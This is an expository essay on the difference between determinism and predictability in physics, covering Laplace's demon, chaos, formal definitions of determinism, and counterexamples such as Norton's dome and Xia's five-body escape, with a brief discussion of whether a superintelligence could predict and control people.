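# Determinism in physics and the limits of prediction

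## The difference between a fixed future and a predictable one

A physical theory is deterministic if its laws, together with a complete description of the world at one time, allow only one future. Newton's mechanics is the usual example. Predictability is how well a particular observer, with a given amount of data and computing power, can say what will happen. The two are easy to confuse, but determinism does not guarantee predictability. Even if everything in the world, including brains, follows deterministic laws, it doesn't follow that a mind with the right theory could predict anything, or that a superintelligence (a machine that far exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task but is still bound by physical law) could predict people and so control them.

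### States, laws and two kinds of probability

A *state* is a theory's complete description of a system at one time. In Newton's mechanics, the state of a planet is its position and velocity. In quantum mechanics, it is usually a wave function, a mathematical object from which physicists calculate the probabilities of measurement results. A *law* connects the state at one time with the state at others. The physicist Jean Bricmont, in *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* (1996), describes a deterministic law as a formula that takes the present state and gives the later one. A stochastic law would give only probabilities for later states, even if the present state were known completely. *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025) quotes the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who defines determinism as the thesis that there is "at any instant exactly one physically possible future".

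The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), used a comet as his example of clockwork motion. Edmond Halley had recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet, and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the start of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and put its closest approach to the Sun at about the beginning of April 1759. Laplace records this as a success. The comet in fact rounded the Sun in mid-March, a few weeks early, which is a small error for an orbit of some 76 years. The case favoured prediction because a few numbers described the comet's state, gravity was the only force that mattered much, and small errors stayed small.

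A coin in the air follows the same mechanics as the comet. Its height, speed and spin determine which face lands up, and experimenters who control the launch closely enough get the same face each time. Someone watching an ordinary toss doesn't know these quantities well enough to predict the result, and so gives heads a probability of one half. That is an *ignorance probability*, which reflects missing knowledge about a definite state. Laplace used three urns, A, B and C, to show that such a probability can change even though the urns' contents stay the same. One urn holds only black balls and the other two hold only white. Someone who knows only this gives a probability of one third to drawing black from urn C. They raise it to one half on learning that urn A holds white balls, and to certainty on learning the same of urn B.

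*Objective chance* would be randomness in what happens that would remain even if someone knew the state and the laws completely. Radioactive decay is a leading candidate. The philosopher David Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness*, held that a radioactive atom has a definite chance of decaying in the coming year, whatever anyone thinks that chance is. Lewis thought the same of a coin about to be tossed, but many philosophers disagree. They say that if the coin's motion is deterministic, the probability of one half can only measure ignorance. Some defend a looser notion of chance that is compatible with deterministic laws, but only the stricter notion bears on whether the future is open.

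### Laplace's demon

Laplace asked his readers to regard the present state of the universe as the effect of its earlier state and the cause of its next one. He then imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it at a single instant, and could analyse all this data. It could describe the movements of the largest bodies and the lightest atom in one formula, and for it, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain".

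Later writers named this intelligence Laplace's demon. The philosopher Tim Maudlin (2025) points out in *Actual Physics, Observation, and Quantum Theory* that Ruđer Bošković had described much the same thing half a century earlier. Bošković's version is more careful in one respect, because it lists the velocity and direction of every point as well as its position. Calculations in mechanics require all of these, since two balls in the same place can be moving in different directions.

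In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) divide the demon's powers into dynamical omniscience (it knows the true law by which the system changes), observational omniscience (it knows the exact starting state) and computational omniscience (it can carry out any calculation as fast as it likes). The demon also has an advantage that usually goes unstated. It can learn the system's state without interacting with it, which no real observer can do.

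To see what the powers are worth separately, Frigg and colleagues gave the demon two apprentices, both with unlimited computing power. The senior one knows the true law but has slightly inexact observations. The junior one has the same inexact observations and a law that is very slightly wrong. They forecast the number of fish in a pond, expressed as a fraction *r* of the most the pond can hold. The junior's law is

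*r*ₜ₊₁ = 4*r*ₜ(1 − *r*ₜ),

with one step per week, and the true law differs from it by a small correction that never shifts a single step by more than about 0.005. Each apprentice starts from the same cloud of 1,024 possible values and moves every one of them forward. After four weeks the two clouds still overlap fairly well. After eight they hardly overlap at all. The senior apprentice cannot name the exact number of fish, but her probabilities remain as good as her data allow, whereas the junior regards as likely what does not happen and as unlikely what does. This is one run of a toy equation, though Frigg and colleagues support it with a general mathematical argument. It suggests that "given the right theory" is a heavier demand than it sounds, because for some systems a nearly right theory will not do.

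Laplace did not expect anyone to acquire these powers. A few lines later he wrote that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he had described, and his book was about probability. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) takes his real point to be that ignorance makes probability necessary. Bricmont calls it a complete mistake to credit him with a dream of perfect prediction. Maudlin goes further and treats the description of what the demon would know as a literary flourish on a claim about determinism alone.

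Laplace did not prove that the future is fixed. In *On the origins and foundations of Laplacian determinism* (2014), Marij van Strien argues that he drew this claim from general philosophical principles, including the principle that nothing happens without a sufficient reason. A proof from mechanics would have needed a theorem about when equations of motion have only one solution, which mathematicians developed later.

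### Why neither implies the other

Bricmont illustrates the distinction with a clock. If a perfectly regular clock is locked in a drawer, anyone who did not see it set cannot say where its hands are. The clock has become unpredictable to them, but it would be odd to say that it had stopped being deterministic.

Determinism is a property of a theory, or of the world if the true theory of the world is deterministic. Predictability is a relation that involves a predictor. In *Randomness is Unpredictability* (2005), the philosopher Antony Eagle defines a prediction in terms of a predictor, a theory, the current state as far as the predictor can discern it, and a length of time. The prediction assigns a probability to each state the system might be in after that time, and the predictor adopts these probabilities as degrees of belief. An event is unpredictable for a predictor if the best method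 available to them gives it a probability below 1. Another predictor may do better with the same event. Eagle cites the statistician Ronald Fisher's imaginary test of a woman who says she can taste whether the milk went into the cup before the tea. She receives eight cups, four of each kind, in an order that must be random to her but that the experimenters know.

Experts have also confused determinism with predictability. Karl Popper defined determinism in terms of predictability. Sir James Lighthill, lecturing to the Royal Society on the three-hundredth anniversary of Newton's *Principia*, apologised on behalf of his colleagues for having spread ideas about the determinism of Newtonian systems that later work had shown to be incorrect. That work was on chaos, deterministic motion in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Bricmont observes that anyone who studies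 this kind of chaos assumes a deterministic law from the outset.

The double pendulum, one rod swinging from the end of another, is a standard example, which Shinbrot, Grebogi and colleagues (1992) studied in *Chaos in a double pendulum*. Two angles and two rates of turning give its state, and in the ideal case without friction, Newton's laws determine a single future path from that state. Yet with enough energy the pendulum tumbles over itself in no evident order, and a forecast of its exact position soon fails. Its average behaviour is more predictable. *Flip rate prediction in the double pendulum* (2026) uses a statistical argument to derive the mean rate at which the pendulum flips over, and the result agrees very well with computer simulations. The paper calls the pendulum a "chaotic clock" because the number of flips over a long stretch measures the time. The method is limited because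 some of the possible motions are regular instead of chaotic, and friction alters the rate.

Radioactive decay is the reverse case, random for each atom but predictable in bulk. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, even the fullest possible description of a radium atom gives only the probability that it will decay within a given time, which is one half for the next half-life. For four atoms, the most likely result after one half-life is two decays, but there is a one in sixteen chance of none and the same chance of four. For *N* independent atoms, the expected number of decays is *N*/2 and the typical deviation is √*N*/2, so the relative error shrinks as 1/√*N*. For 10²⁰ atoms, roughly 40 milligrams of radium, the relative error is one part in ten billion, a precision that few deterministic systems allow.

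The decay might still be deterministic underneath. Allori and Bricmont (2025), in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory*, defend a theory in which particles always have definite positions and move by deterministic laws, and which gives the same laboratory predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics. In that theory, no observer who has to interact with particles can learn their positions precisely enough to predict better than the usual probabilities allow. The radium atom would then be determined but unpredictable, like the double pendulum. The bulk forecast is equally good in either case, because it uses only the probabilities.

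Allori and Bricmont accept that determinism implies predictability *in principle*, since anyone with the exact state and the means to solve the equations could work out the rest. Carl Hoefer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, holds that for humans and other finite agents the two are "simply not logically connected at all". These positions are compatible because they concern different predictors. Determinism implies predictability for the demon because Laplace gave it the abilities it needs, but this doesn't show what a predictor that must gather data and has limited computing power could do. Eagle notes that a system's laws could fix its whole history although no computer program could generate that history, so even in principle a demon that was only a very fast computer could not predict such a system.

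### From determinism to control

The argument under test is that a mind with the right theory can predict anything deterministic. Because people and their societies are physical systems, the argument goes, a sufficiently intelligent machine could predict them, and it could control whatever it could predict.

People's actions can make a difference even if the future is fixed. The view that they can't is fatalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on determinism distinguishes from determinism. In a deterministic world, a patient may recover only because a doctor treated her. Control is therefore possible in such a world, but whether determinism would give a good enough predictor that control depends on six conditions.

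1. The laws, with a complete state, must fix one future. Newton's mechanics has the reputation of doing so, but philosophers and mathematicians have found cases in which its equations appear to permit several.

2. Nature must obey laws of that kind. A theory can be deterministic and false, as Newton's is at the scale of atoms.

3. Someone must be able to measure the state finely enough. Maudlin doubts that anyone could do this for a box of gas, let alone without disturbing it. Distance is a further obstacle, because no signal outruns light: if a destructive pulse of radiation were due to reach the Earth in two days, nobody here could yet know of it.

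4. A machine inside the world must be able to finish the calculation in time. Unlike the demon it is part of what it is trying to predict, and Maudlin mentions logical objections to the idea that any part of the universe could contain a complete description of the whole.

5. The people it wants to predict must be within its reach. Maudlin remarks that no prediction in the history of physics has ever followed the chain of events from the basic laws to the inside of a human skull. Forecasts of behaviour have had to rest on other kinds of evidence.

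6. Prediction must be what control requires. Clairaut predicted the comet and could not have moved it an inch, while a thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather.

If any of the first five fails, a real machine cannot predict everything as the demon does, but many useful predictions may still be possible, as they are with radium. Only evidence can show how much is predictable in a given case, and the amount will differ between a planet, a storm and a voter.

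The last condition matters to both sides of the argument about superintelligence. People who infer vast power from determinism assume that prediction is enough for control, while those who expect chaos or quantum randomness to limit such a machine assume that control requires prediction. The following sections discuss the six conditions in order and then return to these arguments.

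## What makes a scientific theory deterministic

The standard definition of determinism, the idea that the laws of physics fix one future, comes from the logician Richard Montague and the philosophers David Lewis and John Earman. Manchak, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Determinism and Asymmetry in General Relativity*, call a collection of possible worlds deterministic if any two worlds in it that agree on some initial segment agree entirely. A possible world here is a complete history that the theory's laws allow, and an initial segment is everything in that history up to some time. Lewis's version, which Halvorson, Manchak and Weatherall (2026) quote in *Deterministic Theories*, also covers our own world. It is deterministic if no two worlds that obey its laws perfectly can be alike for a while and then diverge.

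The definition doesn't mention causes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why most philosophers of science prefer to leave them out. The start of a football match on television may be enough to send Ted to the fridge for a beer, but not if his phone is about to ring with tragic news or an asteroid is about to hit his house, and nobody could list every such exception. A complete state of the world already includes anything that could interfere, so no list is needed. But to fix everything that happens in the solar system over the next month, that state must cover a sphere one light-month in radius, because light from a star outside any smaller region could arrive within the month and change what somebody does.

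### A theory with three states

Suppose a world has only three possible states, A, B and C, and its state changes once a day. Under one rule, A always becomes B, B becomes C and C becomes A. The theory then allows only three histories: ABCABC…, BCABCA… and CABCAB…. Each starts with a different letter, so any histories that agree on the first day agree on every day, which makes the theory deterministic.

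Under a different rule, the state moves each day to one of the other two, with a probability of one half for each. Over six days this theory allows 3 × 2⁵ = 96 histories. They still include ABCABC, but they also include ABCABA, which matches it for five days and differs on the sixth. Even someone who knew the rule and the first five days completely would have only a one-half chance of predicting the sixth correctly. This probability is an objective chance because the two histories are identical through the fifth day.

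Bishop, in *Determinism and Indeterminism*, calls the deterministic property "unique evolution" and compares it to a film. Each time someone starts *Jurassic Park* from a given frame, the same frames follow. Bishop also requires that a given state always have the same past. The cyclic rule meets both requirements. A rule that turned A, B and C all into B would fail the second, because no one could tell from B which state came before it. It would still satisfy the standard definition, which only requires that a given state always have the same future.

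### When two worlds agree

In the toy theory, we can check whether two histories agree by comparing letters. The comparison is harder in real theories. Halvorson and colleagues describe a world with two identical particles side by side, and a second world in which the particles have swapped places. If these worlds had been exactly alike until now, whether determinism had failed would depend on whether they still agree, and philosophers disagree about whether they do.

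The philosopher John Hawthorne imagines a symmetrical world with two identical ships and a law that exactly one of them will sink. A description without names allows only one outcome, in which one ship sinks and the other doesn't. If the description names the ships Lefty and Righty, there are two possible outcomes, and the laws don't determine which one occurs.

John Earman and John Norton found the same difficulty in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and published it in 1987 as the *hole argument*. The theory describes spacetime as a collection of points with matter and a metric, which gives the distances and durations between the points. Given a spacetime that satisfies Einstein's equations, we can choose a region of its future, called the hole, and smoothly slide the metric and matter inside it together across the points. The shift fades to nothing at the edge, so everything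 outside the hole stays the same. The result also satisfies the equations. The two spacetimes are identical up to the hole, but two stars that collide at point *p* in one collide at point *q* in the other.

If the points of spacetime exist in their own right, the two spacetimes have the same past but different futures, and general relativity is not deterministic. If the two spacetimes are descriptions of one world, there is only one future. No measurement could decide between these views, since every distance, duration and collision is the same in both spacetimes. Earman and Norton saw the loss of determinism under the first view as a reason to reject it, because they thought determinism should fail only for a physical reason.

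### Belot's three definitions

In 1995 the philosopher Gordon Belot gave three exact definitions of "agree." Each uses a *duplication*, which pairs everything in one world, or part of a world, with everything in another and preserves all the properties and relations that matter to the theory.

- D1: if the initial segments of two allowed worlds have a duplication between them, so do the whole worlds.
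- D2: every duplication between initial segments extends to a duplication between the whole worlds.
- D3: every duplication between initial segments extends in exactly one way.

The example of a collapsing column shows how D1 and D2 differ. A perfectly round column stands on a perfectly round planet and buckles when a cone strikes the exact centre of its top. The laws fix the shape of the buckled column but not the direction in which it falls. This world is deterministic under D1, because a world in which the column falls north can be rotated to match one in which it falls east. It is not deterministic under D2, because if the early stages of those two worlds are paired without rotation, they match perfectly until the column buckles, but the pairing cannot be extended past that point.

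The test case for D2 and D3 is a particle that decays into two identical ones. Any pairing of the early stages of two such worlds extends to the later stages, but in two ways, since either product in one world can be paired with either product in the other. Belot thought this left undetermined which product would be which, and Halvorson and colleagues agree.

Belot then argued that even D3 was too weak. In his example, a particle decays into a shell of particles that fly outwards along separate radii. He held that this world counts as deterministic under D3, although one particle could have been in another's place. He concluded that determinism "cannot be a formal property" of theories and depends on how people interpret them. His second argument used electromagnetism, whose equations can be written in terms of potentials. Physicists treat many different potentials as descriptions of the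 same physical situation, which makes the theory deterministic. Belot instead took the equations to describe the charges and velocities of a cloud of point particles that he called "blips". Under this interpretation, the differences between those potentials are physical differences, and the present state no longer fixes the later ones.

Halvorson and colleagues reply that Belot has described two theories rather than one theory with two interpretations. They argue that stating a theory includes specifying which of its models are equivalent, and that this is a mathematical task. The shell of particles is ambiguous for the same reason. D3 rightly counts the world as deterministic if the laws tie each particle to its place, and as indeterministic if they don't. In general relativity as physicists use it, the two spacetimes of the hole argument are equivalent. Adding a name, "Bob", for one particular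 point in each spacetime would create a different theory, which would be indeterministic because no law connects being Bob with anything else.

Once the equivalences are settled, whether a theory is deterministic can be proved or disproved. General relativity satisfies D3 for empty four-dimensional spacetimes that are as large as they can be and that contain a surface representing all of space at one time, from which the rest of the spacetime follows. Manchak and colleagues add that D2 and D3 always give the same verdict in the standard theory, because two duplications that agree on even one open region of a spacetime agree on all of it. In *Logical Dependence of Physical Determinism on Set-theoretic Metatheory*, Clarke-Doane (2026) constructs equations whose determinism depends on the axioms of set theory, though he does not offer them as descriptions of real systems.

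A formal definition accounts well for what physicists do when they call a theory deterministic. It is less likely to persuade someone who believes that spacetime points are real things, because they will say that the dispute is about which models count as equivalent. The dispute makes no difference to prediction, since the rival futures in the hole argument contain exactly the same measurable events. The restriction to spacetimes with a suitable surface matters more, because Einstein's equations also have solutions without one.

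### Determinism without evolution through time

All these definitions compare an early part of a history with what comes later. In *Determinism Beyond Time Evolution*, Adlam (2022) argues that this is too narrow for modern physics. The Wheeler–DeWitt equation, a starting point for some quantum theories of gravity, describes a quantum state of the universe that doesn't change with time. In some proposed accounts of quantum mechanics, later events help determine earlier ones.

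In a variant of the three-state theory, the states are numbered 0, 1 and 2, history lasts three days, and the only law is that the three days' numbers add up to a multiple of 3. If the first day is 0, the history can be 000, 012 or 021, so the theory is indeterministic by the standard definition. Yet the first and last days together determine the middle one, and the law contains no probabilities.

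Adlam therefore treats a law as a constraint, meaning a set of whole histories that must include the actual one. A world satisfies *holistic determinism* if its laws impose definite constraints rather than probabilities over constraints. Holistic determinism is strong if only one history meets all the constraints, and weak if several do. The weak form allows events that are arbitrary but not chancy. Suppose the only law in the three-state world is that the state must change every day. Then B or C must follow A, but nothing determines which, and neither has a probability. Adlam points out that Laplace's determinism is also partly arbitrary, since its laws don't fix the first state of the universe.

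She adds *delocalised* determinism to separate Laplace's case from looser ones. It requires that no two allowed histories differ only in some small region. If a single day counts as a small region, the adding-up law meets this condition, because changing only one number would make the total wrong. The law that the state must change does not meet it, because it allows both ABA and ACA, which differ only in the middle state.

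On this view, events can look random without involving objective chance. Instead of giving each event of some type an 80 per cent chance of a certain outcome, a law could require that 80 per cent of all such events in history have that outcome. Adlam acknowledges that under a law of this kind, the gambler's fallacy could be sound reasoning. If exactly half of a finite number of events must turn out one way, and the first hundred all turn out the other way, the remaining events must make up the difference. She replies that the problem disappears if the number of events is infinite, and that people who saw such a run would in practice suspect a different law.

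Adlam's definition suits theories that have no evolution in time, but it is less useful for prediction. In the adding-up world, nobody on the first day has access to the last day. As Adlam says, a world could be deterministic in her sense even if the facts that fix an event are too far away in space and time for anyone to collect. An argument from the present state to a forecast needs the standard, forward-looking kind of determinism.

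### Whether prediction belongs in the definition

Karl Popper defined "scientific determinism" as the view that every future state of a closed physical system "can be predicted". This made determinism easier to attack, because any limit on prediction, such as a predictor's inability to predict its own future states, would count against it. In *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics*, Caprara and Vulpiani (2016) contrast his definition with Bertrand Russell's. For Russell, a system is deterministic if its state at a later time is a function of certain data from earlier times. Nobody has to know the function or be able to calculate it. Caprara and Vulpiani say that Popper confused how nature behaves with what people can compute. Bricmont makes the same point with his clock in the locked drawer.

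Adlam reports that Montague had a more technical reason for separating determinism from prediction. To deduce a later state from an earlier one, a person must express both states in sentences. All the sentences of a language can go into one endless numbered list, but the instants of continuous time cannot, so there are more instants than sentences. A theory could therefore fix what happens at every instant even if nobody could deduce all of it.

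Rezaei Niya (2024), in *Positivism in Newtonian Mechanics*, takes the opposite side and holds that determinism has meaning only at the level of knowledge. If nobody can predict a system, he asks, for whom is it deterministic? His main example is the equation

*x*ₙ₊₁ = 3.97*x*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ), starting from *x*₀ = 0.5,

which has the same form as the junior apprentice's law for the fish in the pond. He ran it on a computer at several levels of precision and compared the results with a run that kept 300 decimal digits. With 100 digits the two runs stayed together for 364 steps, and by step 419 they differed by more than 0.1. Nobody knows that nature works with unlimited digits, he argues, so chaotic systems are indeterministic in themselves and not merely hard to predict.

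The calculation doesn't support that conclusion. The exact sequence begins 0.5, 0.9925, 0.0295516875. The number of decimal places after *n* steps is 3 × 2ⁿ − 2, which passes three million at the twentieth step, so a computer soon has to round. The errors come from that rounding, since each number in the exact sequence has only one successor. Rezaei Niya raises a better question by asking about nature's digits. The usual account of determinism assumes that the state of the world is perfectly sharp, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If physical quantities are not sharp to infinitely many decimal places, equations like this one are not exactly true of anything. That would be a reason to doubt the theory, but it would not show that the theory allows two futures.

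His other examples come from engineering. He accepts that a computer with a complete map of the pores in a piece of rock could, in theory, predict how easily fluid flows through it. He still calls the flow indeterministic, because no short list of measurements, such as the fraction of the rock that is empty space, predicts it well, and the errors can reach a factor of a hundred. That limit matters to anyone who has to forecast from summaries, but "indeterministic" is a poor word for it, because a better map would remove the error, which no map could do if the flow were a matter of objective chance.

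### Whether determinism is empty

A different objection is that determinism is too easy to satisfy. If the state may contain anything, it may contain the future, and then every world is deterministic. For example, we can make the random version of the three-state theory deterministic by adding to each day's state a hidden script that lists all the letters still to come. The state on the first day is then A together with BCABA…. We also replace the random rule with an instruction to take the next letter from the script and cross it off. Each complete state now has exactly one future, but the inhabitants see just what they saw before.

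According to *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (van Benthem, 2025), Montague noted that theories are easily deterministic if the later state may depend on the earlier one through any function at all. The physicist Nico van Kampen made a similar point with a thought experiment, which Caprara and Vulpiani repeat. One world is not deterministic, and every event in a second world copies an event that happened in the first a million years before. The copying rule is deterministic, yet the people in both worlds have the same experiences. Van Kampen concluded that observation can neither prove nor disprove Laplace's kind of determinism.

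The objection succeeds against the bare claim that *some* deterministic description of the world exists. It is much weaker against claims about a particular theory, which specifies what a state contains. The scripted theory is a different theory from the random one, and it has no merit because we can learn an entry in the script only by waiting for it to happen, and the instruction to read the next letter is compatible with any sequence of letters.

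The state in some respectable theories comes close to containing the future, as the script does, so that alone cannot be what is wrong with the script. Caprara and Vulpiani describe a rule called Bernoulli's shift: take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and drop any whole part. In binary, this removes the first digit after the point, so 0.1101 becomes 0.101 and then 0.01. Someone who recorded only whether the number was below one half at each step would read off the binary digits of the starting number one at a time. The starting number is in effect a script, but it is also a single quantity that a person could measure in advance, at least roughly, and each digit they learned would give them a prediction about a later step.

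Montague's remedy was to require a single formula, rather than just any function, that people can use in every case to calculate the later state from the earlier one. Adlam needs a similar restriction, since anyone can invent constraints that together leave only the actual history. For example, one constraint could allow only the actual history and an imaginary one, and a second could allow only the actual history and a different imaginary one. She answers that the constraints must be the real laws, and that believing laws are simple would help people recognise them. These restrictions still leave intermediate cases, such as the theory that Allori and Bricmont defend. In that theory, particle positions fix the results of experiments through a single general law, but nobody can learn the positions precisely enough to use them.

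### What a deterministic theory leaves uncertain

A deterministic theory contains no objective chance about what follows from a given state. Any probabilities people still use must have another source, such as ignorance of the state. An observer who is certain of the cyclic rule but has never looked at the three-state world might give each letter a probability of one third. After a single look, they could work out the letter for every later day, whereas under the random rule they would learn only today's letter.

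The other source of uncertainty is doubt about the theory. Suppose the observer is 90 per cent confident in the cyclic rule, gives the other 10 per cent to the random one, and sees the state A. The probability of B tomorrow is 0.9 + 0.05, or 95 per cent, although the theory they favour makes B certain. If the next ten changes all follow the cycle, the odds in favour of the cyclic rule rise from 9:1 to 9,216:1, because the random rule gave such a run a probability of 1 in 1,024. The doubt never reaches zero, and no observations could distinguish the cyclic rule from a script that happened to read ABCABC….

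Doubts about real theories are harder to quantify. Bishop points out that applying any theory to the world assumes that its mathematical states correspond faithfully to the real possibilities. This is hard to defend for systems in which a small change can have large effects, and such systems are common. But a theory can still predict well without being strictly true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical world that is deterministic except that, once every thousand years in each region a thousand light-years in radius, particles appear from nowhere. Determinism would be false in that world, but this would hardly affect predictions over a human lifetime.

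## Mathematical proofs about whether the equations of physics fix one future

Newton's mechanics is known for being deterministic because of its equations of motion. The equations give the accelerations of a set of bodies from their positions and velocities, and these can be used to calculate where the bodies will be a moment later, and so on. Mathematicians can prove whether this allows only one future. For most textbook forces, it does. There are exceptions in mechanics, in the theory of fluids and in Einstein's theory of gravity, and mathematicians proved some of the most important ones about fluids only in 2025 and 2026.

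### When an equation has only one solution

A differential equation connects a quantity with its own rate of change. For a particle of unit mass that moves along a line, Newton's second law is

*r*″ = *F*(*r*),

where *r* is the particle's position, *r*″ its acceleration and *F*(*r*) the force at that position. A solution is a complete path that satisfies the equation at every moment. The motion is deterministic if only one solution starts from each combination of position and velocity.

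This is certain to be so if the force meets the *Lipschitz condition*, which requires a constant *K* such that

|*F*(*r*₁) − *F*(*r*₂)| ≤ *K*|*r*₁ − *r*₂|

for every pair of positions. In words, the force at two places may differ by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance between them. A spring meets the condition because its pull is proportional to its stretch.

To see why the condition works, take two solutions that start from the same state, and let *D* be the gap between their positions plus the gap between their velocities. The gap in position can grow no faster than the gap in velocity. The gap in velocity can grow no faster than the difference between the two forces, which is at most *K* times the gap in position. So *D* grows at a rate of at most *LD*, where *L* is the larger of 1 and *K*, and therefore

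*D*(*t*) ≤ *D*(0)e^(*Lt*).

Since *D*(0) is zero, *D* stays at zero, and the two solutions are the same. The inequality still allows chaos, in which a small but nonzero initial gap between solutions grows exponentially.

Bishop points out that theorems of this kind guarantee a unique solution only for some stretch of time, which may be short. For example, the equation *x*′ = *x*², starting from *x* = 1 at *t* = 0, has the unique solution *x* = 1/(1 − *t*). This solution grows without bound as *t* approaches 1, so the equation gives no value for *x* at *t* = 1 or later.

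### Exceptions in nineteenth-century mechanics

Augustin-Louis Cauchy proved the first theorem of this type in work he began in the 1820s, for forces with a continuous derivative. Rudolf Lipschitz published his weaker condition in 1876, unaware of any earlier literature. Both results came too late for Laplace to use in 1814. He did know that differential equations can have several solutions, and *The Norton dome and the nineteenth century foundations of determinism* (van Strien, 2014) credits him with important work on the subject in 1772. Bošković came nearer to a proper condition by requiring the forces between particles to follow a continuous curve, which *Was physics ever deterministic?* (van Strien, 2021) counts in his favour. But continuity alone is not enough to fix one future, as the next example shows.

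In 1806 Siméon Denis Poisson considered a force *F*(*r*) = *cr*ᵃ, with *a* between 0 and 1, which pushes a particle away from the point *r* = 0. The force is continuous and is zero at that point. A particle that starts there at rest can stay for ever, but the equation also has a solution in which it moves off. Poisson called this "a kind of paradox", because he had no doubt that the motion must be completely determined. He chose the solution at rest because both the velocity and the force were zero, and in 1833 he wrote that nature contains no forces of this type. In his mechanics course of 1845, Jean-Marie Duhamel told students that the equation of motion and the starting conditions determine a particle's path for all time. In the next sentence he warned them not to overlook any of the equation's solutions. Like Poisson, he used physical reasoning to choose between them.

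Joseph Boussinesq, writing in the 1870s, thought Poisson's choice unjustified. If force is just mass times acceleration, then zero force means that the acceleration is zero at that moment, not that the particle will remain at rest. He built a theory of life and free will on cases where the equations left several paths open. In his theory, a "directive principle" outside physics could select one of these paths without exerting any force. In rival theories of the period, the will had to push matter at least slightly.

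Boussinesq's examples included a particle at the top of a smooth dome, for a family of dome shapes. He doubted that such a dome could exist, because real surfaces have friction and bend under a weight. He found pairs of atoms more plausible as an example. If their attraction turned to repulsion at a certain distance, one atom might circle the other there for an indefinite time and then leave. This required certain quantities to have exact values, which he admitted would hardly ever happen by accident. He suggested that living things prepare the right conditions in their own chemistry and pass them on by heredity.

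Van Strien concludes that most of these men assumed determinism rather than deriving it from physics. When the equations allowed more than one future, they looked for whatever else must determine which one would occur.

### Norton's dome

The philosopher John Norton published a simpler example in 2003. A ball, treated as a point of unit mass, sits at the top of a frictionless dome. At a distance *r* from the top, measured along the surface, the dome has dropped by a height

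*h* = (2/3*g*)*r*^(3/2),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The force along the surface is *g* times the slope, which comes to √*r*. The equation of motion is therefore

*r*″ = √*r*.

One solution is *r* = 0 at all times, since both sides are then zero and the ball stays where it is. But for any time *T* there is another, in which *r* = 0 until *T* and afterwards

*r* = (*t* − *T*)⁴/144.

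Differentiating *r* gives a velocity of *r*′ = (*t* − *T*)³/36 and an acceleration of *r*″ = (*t* − *T*)²/12. The square root of *r* is also (*t* − *T*)²/12, so the path satisfies the equation. At *t* = *T* the position, velocity and acceleration are all zero, so none of them jumps when the ball starts to move. With *r* in metres and *t* in seconds, the ball is 7 millimetres from the top one second after *T* and 4.3 metres from it after five seconds.

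The ball can start to slide at any time *T* and in any direction. The equation assigns no probabilities to these possibilities, so the ball's departure is, in Adlam's terms, arbitrary but not chancy.

The Lipschitz condition fails at the top. Between the top and a point at distance *r*, the force changes by √*r*, so the ratio of this change to the distance is 1/√*r*. The ratio is 10 at one centimetre, 100 at a tenth of a millimetre and 1,000 at a thousandth of a millimetre. It grows without limit as *r* approaches zero, so no constant *K* is large enough for all distances.

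On an ordinary rounded dome, the force near the top is proportional to *r*. A ball rolled up this dome with exactly enough speed to reach the top keeps getting closer but never arrives, because its distance from the top shrinks as e^(−*t*). On Norton's dome, a ball with exactly the right speed arrives in a finite time and stops. Newton's laws also allow the reverse of this motion, in which a ball sits at the top for a while and then slides off.

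### Whether the dome belongs to Newton's theory

Critics have mostly accepted the mathematics and argued that the dome is not a proper Newtonian system. Van Strien describes several such arguments. Alexandre Korolev considers the indeterminism an artefact of impossible idealisations, including perfect rigidity and zero friction. David Malament points to the shape of the surface, whose slope is continuous but whose curvature becomes infinite at the top.

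Henrik Zinkernagel objects on different grounds. He reads Newton's first law as a claim about causes: a body at rest stays at rest until a force makes it move. No force acts at the top of the dome, so on this reading the ball must stay there. He also replaces the differential equation with one that advances in short steps and calculates each change of velocity from the force at the previous step. If the force and velocity both start at zero, they stay zero at every step, however short the steps, so the solution is unique.

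Norton answers the first kind of objection that nearly every textbook problem in mechanics involves idealisations like these. Many include sharp edges, which are more irregular than his dome. He intends the example to explore "the properties of Newtonian theory, not the actual world". He also holds that the ball obeys the first law. At *T*, the last instant of rest, there is no force and no acceleration, and at every later instant a force exactly accounts for the acceleration. There is no first instant of motion at which a cause could be missing. Zinkernagel's argument therefore depends on reading more into the law than the equation contains.

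The philosopher Charlotte Werndl (2016), in an article also called *Determinism and Indeterminism*, holds that whether Newtonian physics is deterministic depends on how one defines Newtonian mechanics. This is hard to dispute. If the theory allows any force that is a function of position, it allows the dome. Requiring forces to meet the Lipschitz condition excludes the dome, but it also makes determinism partly an assumption of the theory instead of a discovery about it.

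The dome has no practical importance for prediction. A ball released one atom's width from the top would be a metre away in about three and a half seconds, so nobody will see a ball stay at the top for an hour. Norton accepts that quantum mechanics rules out placing a particle exactly at the top and exactly at rest.

### Bodies that arrive from infinity

Newton's equations can also fail to fix the future of point masses moving under gravity, the case Laplace had most in mind, even without a specially shaped surface. In 1897 Paul Painlevé conjectured that such bodies could fly off to infinity in a finite time. Zhihong Xia proved in 1992 that five bodies can do this under gravity alone, without colliding. In his arrangement, two pairs of bodies orbit in parallel planes and a fifth shuttles back and forth between them. The energy comes from the members of each pair falling closer together, and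 because they are points, they can approach each other without limit and release as much energy as the motion requires. The distances grow, but the speeds grow fast enough that each trip takes less time. If the first trip took an hour and each later trip took half as long as the one before, infinitely many trips would fit into two hours.

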